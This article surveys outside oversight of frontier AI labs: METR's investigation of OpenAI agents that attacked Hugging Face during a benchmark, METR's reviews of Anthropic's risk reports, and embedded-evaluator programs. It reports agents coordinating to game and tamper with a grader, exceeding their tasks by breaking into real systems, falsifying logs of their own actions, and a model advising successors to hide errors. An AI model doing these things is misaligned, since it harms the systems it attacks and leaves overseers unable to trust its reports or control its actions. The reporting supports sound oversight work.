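In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI had been running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit weaknesses in software, but attacking Hugging Face was not part of the task. According to The Decoder, METR responded by asking companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth. It wanted the investigations to establish the agents' motives and how training and deployment had produced them. Ideally, independent researchers would carry out the investigations or at least review them.

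OpenAI allowed a version of this. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work on OpenAI's premises. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research joined them as a contractor. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

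The original plan was for a two-day visit at the end of July. In their first report, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, so OpenAI invited them back for two days in early August. In their second report, they said that the data was incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again in mid-August to examine a fuller set. The extra visits improved the result. For example, the investigators had thought that a label which kept appearing in the agents' messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name.

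By the end they had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw reasoning. They used these to reconstruct the week of July 7 to 13.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work in isolation. It had unintentionally given some of them impossible tasks, in which the weakness they were told to exploit could not be exploited. Many of these agents looked for a way to cheat and, in the process, discovered that other agents were working alongside them. One set up a message board. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had sent over a thousand messages on it, and by July 13 about 1,200 agents had taken part.

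Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written for Redwood, reports that the agents took four hours to find a way to produce correct-looking answers. But they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any answer they had obtained improperly, so they spent days on shared projects to deceive or tamper with this check. As far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never built it, and the agents could have cheated successfully at once. Some agents put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to gain information for the group. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active.

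The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. About 700 agents joined in, and the investigators show that agents did so despite recognizing it was outside their assigned tasks.

The investigation also changed the explanation of why the agents attacked. According to The Decoder, OpenAI had at first reported that they broke in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the scorer worked. A company that thought its agents were trying to steal answers might respond mainly by guarding its answer keys better. That would leave most of the problem in place if hundreds of agents with impossible tasks were cooperating to defeat the grading.

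### How far the Hugging Face findings can be trusted

The three investigators did not have time to read the more than one thousand extremely long transcripts, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as "often-unreliable." An AI classifier sorted the messages of the agents under investigation, but it separated attempts to trick the scorer from attempts to alter logs so poorly that the investigators merged the two categories. Such errors probably don't change the broad findings. Misclassification is unlikely to account for a message board with 70,000 entries, for example. It could more easily distort finer estimates, such as the finding that 60% of messages concerned Hugging Face at the height of the attack.

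The agents had also interfered with the evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions, always on a small scale. That figure includes only the falsification they detected. A small fraction of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and the investigators could not explain why many agents stopped at the same moment early on July 12.

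OpenAI set the scope and chose the dates, and the investigators answered seven agreed questions. They did not examine earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, the quality of OpenAI's internal investigation, or its plans to prevent a repeat. METR had asked for an account of both what the agents were trying to do and how training had made them inclined to do it, but these limits left the investigators better placed to describe the first than to explain the second. Readers also have to rely on OpenAI's own account of whether it has fixed the problem.

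OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. They said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on structure, emphasis and tone, and the investigators made some changes in response. While editing, they were aware that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident.

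OpenAI published its own report, which drew partly on the outside investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not see the report before publication or check its claims. The available evidence suggests that the outside investigation complemented OpenAI's. The company was still examining the incident when the outside investigators arrived, and its staff collected more data at their request. There is no sign that OpenAI did less of its own work as a result, although outsiders could not easily tell if it had.

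### Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report

METR had a longer history with Anthropic, which publishes periodic risk reports arguing that its models are acceptably safe. One subject they cover is automated research and development (R&D). If AI takes over much of the work of building better AI, dangerous abilities could appear faster than anyone can prepare for them.

In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of risks from automated R&D in Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the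 possibility that AI could substantially speed up research at an earlier stage than its argument assumed. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report also relied on internal tests and monitoring that Anthropic summarized but did not publish. METR had seen some of this evidence through other projects, but it did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

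Anthropic published its next report on August 14. It covered the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) from "very low" to "low." It also disclosed Model 2, an internal model that it did not plan to release. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe AI had doubled the speed. It was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further improvement.

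METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's Risk Report on very different terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* on October 20. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight.

The section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) that METR reviewed makes a long argument from eight claims. These include claims that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little expected harm, and that severe misalignment it doesn't know about, affecting a model's behavior everywhere, is very unlikely. A reviewer with only the report can test whether such claims fit together and whether the evidence described would support them, but not whether Anthropic described the evidence correctly.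 In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator thezvi summed up METR's view as questioning the report's methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the October review or veto it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes after the company commented, but changed no conclusions. They had agreed to these terms before Anthropic announced a new arrangement for independent evaluators with employee-level access, and they expected different terms in future.

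METR had seen far more evidence for the other review, which came out on November 5. It had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's R&D, with access to a private version of the risk report and extensive other internal data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

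These findings can both be true, because an early-warning threshold is supposed to be reached before the danger is high. The second is less comfortable for Anthropic, because a safety framework works only if the company notices when it has reached one of its own thresholds. METR, an outsider with access to the internal evidence, was less sure than Anthropic that the company had not yet reached this one. METR also judged that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

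Cotra went further than the official review. In a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, she wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This was her own reading of the company's safety framework and her METR colleagues' findings.

METR's requests also led Anthropic to discover an incident it had overlooked. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that, while assembling transcripts for METR in August, the company came across a set that its own earlier search had missed, and that these revealed a fourth case of Claude breaking into a real system during a test.

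### How METR measured Anthropic's speed

On the same day, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From August 12 to October 29, its researchers had examined Anthropic's data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. They estimated that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range for this figure as 1.3 to 3 times.

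The most concrete evidence was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks so that models of different ages can be compared on one scale. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

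In an invented example, an index that had been rising by 10 points a year would rise by 19 at the new rate, with an interval of 15 to 28. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on these benchmarks in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before.

The confidence interval excludes zero change, which is fairly strong evidence that progress on this index sped up. But METR warned that the index might exaggerate the real improvement, because benchmarks favor tasks whose answers are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 might also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the apparent speedup would be a return to normal. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low for future years if AI takes over more of the research. NDTV reports some disagreement and uncertainty within METR's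 team.

METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speedup came from the use of AI in Anthropic's research, though it called this number very uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, had not caused the speedup. Researchers at Anthropic told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant. Fully autonomous AI contributions did not yet matter much in the most important parts of training, but the researchers saw signs that they might soon.

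In informal polls, staff using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with an older model, Claude Mythos 5. Infobae reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence because people had given them with little effort and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. This is consistent with METR's objections in May to a staff survey that pointed the other way, supporting Anthropic's reassuring conclusion.

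### What was new in METR's estimate

Anthropic had already reported an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists three of them, called Models 2, 3 and 4 in the report, which finished training between July and October. The two figures are consistent, since 1.7 is well within the confidence interval around METR's estimate.

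METR's "about twice as fast" does not directly contradict Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet made its research move twice as fast. METR compared the recent pace with an earlier period, when Anthropic's staff were already using some AI, whereas Anthropic compared its pace with that of a hypothetical company that used none. The dates also differ. And if the pace doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate, which is still less than double. METR's objection to the August report therefore rests on its reading of all the internal evidence.

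METR added a view of models that outsiders could not see and an independent judgment about the cause. Thezvi notes that with public models alone, one could still have argued that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. The newer internal models made that argument much harder to maintain. Thezvi also points out that METR's researchers had not expected a large acceleration, and that Greenblatt had forecast a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Any initial bias among the researchers was therefore toward a lower number, which makes it less likely that they simply found what they were looking for.

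METR also looked for bottlenecks that might slow Anthropic down within a year, such as shortages of data or computing power, and found no convincing evidence of any. This is the weakest of its main findings. METR's view changed several times during the assessment, and it said it was not confident.

### What Anthropic removed

METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions freely. ETV Bharat reports that the redactions prevented METR from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration, and thezvi adds that they removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

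Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees the company's safety framework, wrote in a longer explanation reprinted by ETV Bharat that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive. He added that publishing them might also show competitors how to speed up, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision but said the company was still weighing the arguments.

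The safety argument is reasonable, because if a particular training method accounts for much of the speedup, naming it could well help others catch up. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and nobody outside the company can tell how many of them safety alone would have justified. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, so it had more reason than usual to protect its commercial secrets. It had no obvious reason to hide the headline result, though, since investors may welcome the news that a company's products are improving twice as fast.

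The approach to risk assessment that METR set out on October 14 protected readers by letting METR disclose whether Anthropic had used its redaction right and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The November assessment includes a table of important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Together, the table and notes in the text cover every redaction that METR considered important to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. Readers can see from the table where the gaps are, which is much better than no disclosure, but they cannot judge the quality of the missing evidence.

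That is a serious limitation here because, according to METR, much of the material Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment in weighing ambiguous evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it. METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than it considered ideal.

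| Assessment | What METR saw | What the company could do to the text | Redactions METR declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report (four companies) | Internal models with their reasoning; non-public information on use and monitoring | Remove or anonymize non-public facts about itself, but not block publication | None important beyond those noted in the text |
| Hugging Face investigation (OpenAI) | About 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files | Remove non-public information, except the general scope and terms | None important beyond those noted in the text |
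| October review (Anthropic) | The internal risk report | Remove any part or veto the whole | None |
| November assessment (Anthropic) | Internal data, results for unreleased models, interviews, the private risk report | Remove non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

The company removed nothing from the October review, where it had the most power over the text, but removed a great deal from the November assessment, where it had less. This is probably because the November researchers had seen much more that the company had reason to hide. If so, the share of a report that a company removes is a poor measure of its openness. Anthropic showed METR more in the autumn than many developers have shown anyone, yet the published result was harder to check than a light review of a single document.

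Another assessor with the same access could repeat METR's analysis without publishing the secrets. If the two groups independently reached similar estimates, readers would have much better reason to accept the figure, even without seeing the evidence. Instead, McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks, including where it stood against its safety framework. That report may explain more, but it will come from the company that decided on the redactions.

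## Anthropic's embedded evaluators

METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic were separate projects, each with its own terms. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. He committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not its competitors did, and called on governments to require them to do the same.

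Amodei wanted these embedded evaluators to check whether a company follows its safety practices and commitments, and to report incidents. They would also help assess alignment, both in finished models and in the training process. A tester who sees only the finished model may find that it misbehaves but be unable to tell what in its training caused this.

The proposal was part of a larger plan to slow how fast AI models improve. Amodei's reasons for slowing down were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so it will want proof that they are slowing down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei as saying that embedded evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the practices it claims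 to. He expected voluntary agreements between developers to work better with evaluators permanently in place.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would give evaluators similar access. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed the idea but warned against letting a handful of entities control oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia put the responsibility on each company. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* quotes him as saying that a company should not release a product unless it is confident the product is safe. That is sound advice, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether a company's confidence is justified.

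### Accenture

Six days after the essay, Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty's staff will red-team Anthropic's models (deliberately try to make them misbehave), assess their alignment and test their safeguards. The agreement is not exclusive, so Accenture can do the same for other developers.

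Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, so Anthropic's investment is not simply a fee to Accenture. Anthropic does, however, pay Accenture directly for the evaluation work. In its announcement, Anthropic justified this by citing the work's importance and urgency, but said that pooled or government sources should fund it in the long term.

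Anthropic and Accenture were already doing a lot of business together before the evaluation deal. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a multi-year partnership with Accenture to bring its Claude models into large companies (Anthropic, 2025). They formed a joint business group, and Anthropic said about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture also became a leading partner for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and planned to offer it to tens of thousands of its own developers. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was the largest user of Claude Code by the time of the evaluation deal.

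An Accenture evaluator who finds a serious fault in Claude will therefore be criticizing a product that Accenture's consultants recommend to clients. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture had announced a similar partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. Accenture is less dependent on Claude because it can recommend OpenAI's products too, but working with both companies gives it little reason to draw attention to a danger that all frontier models share.

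Accenture also has practical experience that a small research group lacks, because it helps businesses and governments in many industries put AI to use. Anthropic wants evaluators with this experience. A consultant who has watched a bank connect Claude to its payment system may think of failures that would not occur to someone who has only tested models in isolation.

Anthropic admitted in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. It described them in general as having access comparable to an employee's. But four weeks later it said that all its partnerships except METR's were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. So in mid-October the first company Anthropic had named as an embedded evaluator did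 not yet have employee-level access.

### METR's six researchers

Anthropic announced METR's access on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

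The evaluators cannot see customer data, legally privileged material, or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic fears that details of the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share those details, after internal approval, when the matter is important enough. It has also separated the team from the rest of METR, so even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see what the six evaluators are doing.

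These exceptions are reasonable, but each could hide something an evaluator needs. Without customer data, evaluators would find it harder to study how people misuse Claude. A new architecture might let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people cannot read, which would weaken the monitoring that METR is supposed to assess. Legal privilege may matter most after a serious incident, because companies often have lawyers direct the investigation, and parts of it could then be off limits to the people whose job includes reporting incidents.

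METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

How much protection this gives depends on the categories. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists them as customer data, privileged material and architecture. CNA and Infobae say METR cannot see these at all. If so, there would be little to redact. But Anthropic also counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and both are central to any estimate of how fast its models are improving. If the new categories cover them, Anthropic could redact a future report as heavily as METR's November assessment, which began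 before the new arrangement.

METR got these terms after some bargaining. According to CNA, Reuters had reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI, worried about trade secrets, wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish. One person familiar with the talks said that Anthropic had recently become more open. Another said that disputes arise because information a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. The day before the announcement, METR had published its own proposals for developers, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR promised to describe the limitations of its work in its report.

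The commentator thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the original commitment excellent but writes that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators fully employee-like access, mainly because of the intellectual property they have to protect. His description of the access seems fair for Anthropic, since many of its employees presumably know the architecture of the models they work on. But the six researchers can see far more than an outsider who tests a released model.

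### Three tiers of outside evaluator

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is building.

| Tier | What the evaluator may see | What the evaluator may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | What it needs for a narrowly defined investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Middle | More information | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require redactions, and the evaluator can challenge them publicly |
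| Top | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, with the exceptions described above | Much the same as in the middle tier |

SecureBio is in the lowest tier. It published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after this review.

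There is a case for placing tight restrictions on new evaluators at first, because careless publication about biology could do real harm and a company cannot know in advance how well an outside group will keep secrets. But a lack of bad news from the lowest tier is little reassurance, because Anthropic could have declined to approve its publication. Evaluators that want promotion to a tier with more access also have an incentive to please Anthropic, because they depend on the goodwill of the company they are assessing.

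### Who counts as independent

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent." According to The Straits Times, they set minimum conditions for an evaluating organization: frontier AI companies should not own or govern it, and it should not have other significant commercial business with them or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

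Accenture fails the condition about other business. Anthropic also pays it directly, but that alone is not a breach, because the letter rules out only payment that depends on the findings. This rule is fairly weak, because an evaluator on a flat fee still wants to be hired again, as the auditors in Gujarat did.

Anthropic's own criteria for evaluators are expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish. It counts evaluators as independent if they hold no shares in the company they evaluate and do not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture could probably survive losing Anthropic's business, so it may well pass this test of independence while failing the one in the letter.

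METR appears to satisfy the letter's conditions. Critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its links to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), a fierce blog post from the week of the pledge, describes the links in more detail. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Several prominent METR staff used to work at Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main donors have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's recent funding includes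 $10 million from a program at RAND, a research organization, which Coefficient had funded. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof.

METR's reply is compatible with all of this, because METR can refuse every payment from Anthropic and still receive money indirectly, from people who own part of the company. Gyges also counts METR's free use of the companies' models as a payment worth millions of dollars. METR can't test the models without some such access, so the free use is harder to avoid than a fee would be.

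Gyges argues that an accountant with such personal ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit, and that METR should have an accounting firm publicly review its conflicts of interest. This is a good suggestion that METR could adopt without giving up any of its access, though the ties would remain. Few people understand frontier models well enough to do this work, and many of them know each other, so a rule that excluded everyone with friends at Anthropic might exclude most of the competent candidates.

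The best evidence of METR's independence is its public criticism of Anthropic. METR faulted the company's risk reports in May and again in November, which a captured evaluator would have been unlikely to do. But the November finding about the speed of Anthropic's research is somewhat weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei had already been warning that AI was accelerating. Criticism that contradicted Anthropic's public position would be stronger evidence.

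Anthropic also chose both evaluators. Experts told Reuters that this is a concern in itself, and it applies to METR as much as to Accenture.

### Money and staff

Anthropic holds that no satisfactory funding system exists yet and that it will try several in the meantime. It pays Accenture, but has discussed pilots with METR and other organizations, which would use their own money, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It had already proposed pooled or government funding in June in its Advanced AI Framework, a policy document, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*.

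In a pooled system, developers could pay into a common fund that pays the evaluators, perhaps in proportion to their revenue. An evaluator would then lose nothing if a developer disliked its report. But pooling the money only partly solves the problem if each developer can still choose its evaluator. The Gujarat experiment changed both who paid and who chose. Government funding would also free evaluators from depending on developers, but it would make them dependent on officials, who may have their own preferences among companies and evaluators.

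The planned sums are large for such a small field. If Anthropic and Accenture each spend $1 billion evenly over five years, together they will spend $400 million a year, which is 40 times METR's $10 million from the RAND program. The comparison is rough because it sets a plan for building capacity against one grant, but it suggests that most of the field's growth could happen in firms that developers pay, unless pooled or public money arrives soon.

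Staffing may be a tighter constraint than funding. Gyges gives METR's total staff as about 35. Placing six evaluators at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord in September would take 36 people, so METR could not staff the arrangement at all six even if its employees did nothing else.

Six evaluators may be too few for Anthropic alone, which employs thousands of people. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag. He was glad that METR had the access, but pointed out that its team will have as much to read as an employee does. The team will have to keep up with risk reviews, training documents, incident reports and test results while designing its own tests. In his experience of security audits, two people find real problems in the parts of a large system they have time to examine, but they don't get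 to the rest. He thinks the number of embedded evaluators should grow as the models become more capable.

John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was more enthusiastic in the same article and hoped that the arrangement would become standard. His view is compatible with Krell's. Six people with good access can follow up a suspicion or check a particular claim, such as whether a promised safeguard was running on a given day, but they cannot assure the public that nothing else is wrong. They also cannot easily get help, because the rest of METR is not allowed to see their work.

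A small team can still affect how records it never examines are kept, because Anthropic's staff have a reason to keep all of them in order if they cannot predict which ones the evaluators will open. The re-checks in Gujarat probably worked partly this way, but six people could check only a much smaller share of Anthropic's internal records.

### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei supported his proposal with a precedent from banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Anthropic made the same comparison in October. A large bank understands its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to notice dangerous behavior before it harms the public. Clubic reports that Anthropic acknowledged the parallel is imperfect.

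The comparison with bank examiners explains why evaluators should work inside the company. Too much happens inside a developer, as in a bank, for a visitor to understand it from documents the company has selected. Otherwise, the comparison mostly counts against Anthropic's arrangement. Krell notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Rotation also limits the friendships that worry METR's critics.

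The greater difference is in authority. Bank examiners work for the state, and a bank cannot opt out of supervision the law requires, whereas METR works at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges thinks Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, and that METR's staff will know they can lose their place if they cause too much trouble. Removing them would harm Anthropic, because it made its promise in public and METR would be free to complain. But the harm would be smallest when public interest in AI safety had faded.

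### Who decides what to do with a finding

When Anthropic announced the Accenture deal, it said that embedded evaluators "do not reduce our accountability, but help to make it more verifiable." It added that the safety of its models remained its own responsibility.

Suppose METR's team discovers that a monitoring system Anthropic had promised to run on its internal agents was switched off for two weeks. The team can ask the staff responsible what happened and report the lapse to Anthropic's leaders. Anthropic then decides whether to repair the system, discipline anyone, or delay the next model. If it does nothing, METR can publish the finding. Anthropic can remove details in the agreed categories, and METR can say so if it considers a removal unjustified. Any further pressure has to come from customers, investors, journalists, legislators or courts.

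Under these terms, the first part of Anthropic's statement is correct. The evaluators don't make decisions, so the company cannot say that someone else approved a release. The second part is true of METR but hardly of an evaluator in the lowest tier. If Anthropic ignores such an evaluator and also refuses permission to publish, the public will learn nothing new.

Accountability also requires someone with the power to demand an answer, and the arrangement gives nobody that power. The evaluators can publicize a failure but cannot make Anthropic correct it. Gyges argues that the company could have signed an agreement giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish. Such an agreement might, for example, require Anthropic to reply in writing to every serious finding within 30 days, or forbid a release until the reply was published. The 30-day requirement would be a small burden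 on Anthropic and would leave it responsible for the decision.

The arrangement does not appear to reduce Anthropic's legal liability either. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei set out principles for legislation on frontier AI. In a passage that thezvi quotes, he says that regulation should not weaken existing liability or protect companies that comply from claims, and that developers should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under that standard, a published warning that Anthropic had ignored could help an injured person in court, while a favorable report could help Anthropic show that it had taken reasonable care.

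Substitution could also happen less visibly, in daily work. Anthropic's own staff do red-teaming, alignment assessments and safeguard tests. The company could pay Accenture to do more of this work instead of hiring its own testers, and still truthfully say that safety remained its responsibility. Outsiders could notice the change only if Anthropic regularly published the size and budget of its internal testing teams, or if METR's researchers, who sit near those teams, reported it.

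Amodei's November principles would also make embedded evaluators a legal requirement, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on the pace of development. This would meet part of Gyges's objection, because Anthropic could no longer end the arrangement at will. The law would still have to specify who chooses the evaluators and whether a company must act on what they find. Thezvi, who supports independent audits of developers' risk reports, similarly asks who would do the auditing and who would decide whether the reports were good enough.

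## OpenAI's embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organizations would work inside the company as "embedded assessors." OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Two months earlier, in response to Anthropic's pledge, Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. The agreements give the assessors much less access than he promised, but they will see much that OpenAI has withheld from earlier outside testers.

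The program focuses on models that are still in training or that OpenAI uses in-house. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, had argued for this in September. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a test of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model might also do its worst damage before release, for example by tampering with the training of its successor.

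### Four assignments

Apollo has the broadest assignment. Six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will look for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment, its developer's control over it, or the alignment and control of later models. Thezvi quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess:

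- Training did not give the models an incentive to subvert.
- Strong tests do not bring subversion out.
- The models have not attempted it during use inside OpenAI.
- If a model did reason its way toward subversion, OpenAI could detect that reasoning.

If the last claim is false, the evidence for the second and third would be worth little, because a model that could hide its reasoning might pass the tests and leave nothing suspicious in the logs.

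The first claim is also open to doubt. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and an automated grader rewards the attempts it scores highly. Apollo and OpenAI found in earlier joint work that models can increasingly favor what the grader rewards over what users ask for as this training goes on. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, OpenAI also published a finding that, during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from the user.

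To test the claims, Apollo will get relevant code and data, as well as records of reinforcement learning runs, including the rewards and any available reasoning. It can also query checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Apollo will publish two reports, one on training incentives and one on the other three claims.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, looking for misbehavior that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run. It can sample checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at tasks, and alerts from OpenAI's monitoring. This should help explain how training produces such behavior, which the Hugging Face investigators could not examine properly. But studying one run reveals little about OpenAI's other models. METR had proposed a broad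 survey of misalignment and had asked to analyze internal incidents. OpenAI concedes in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive" than the proposal.

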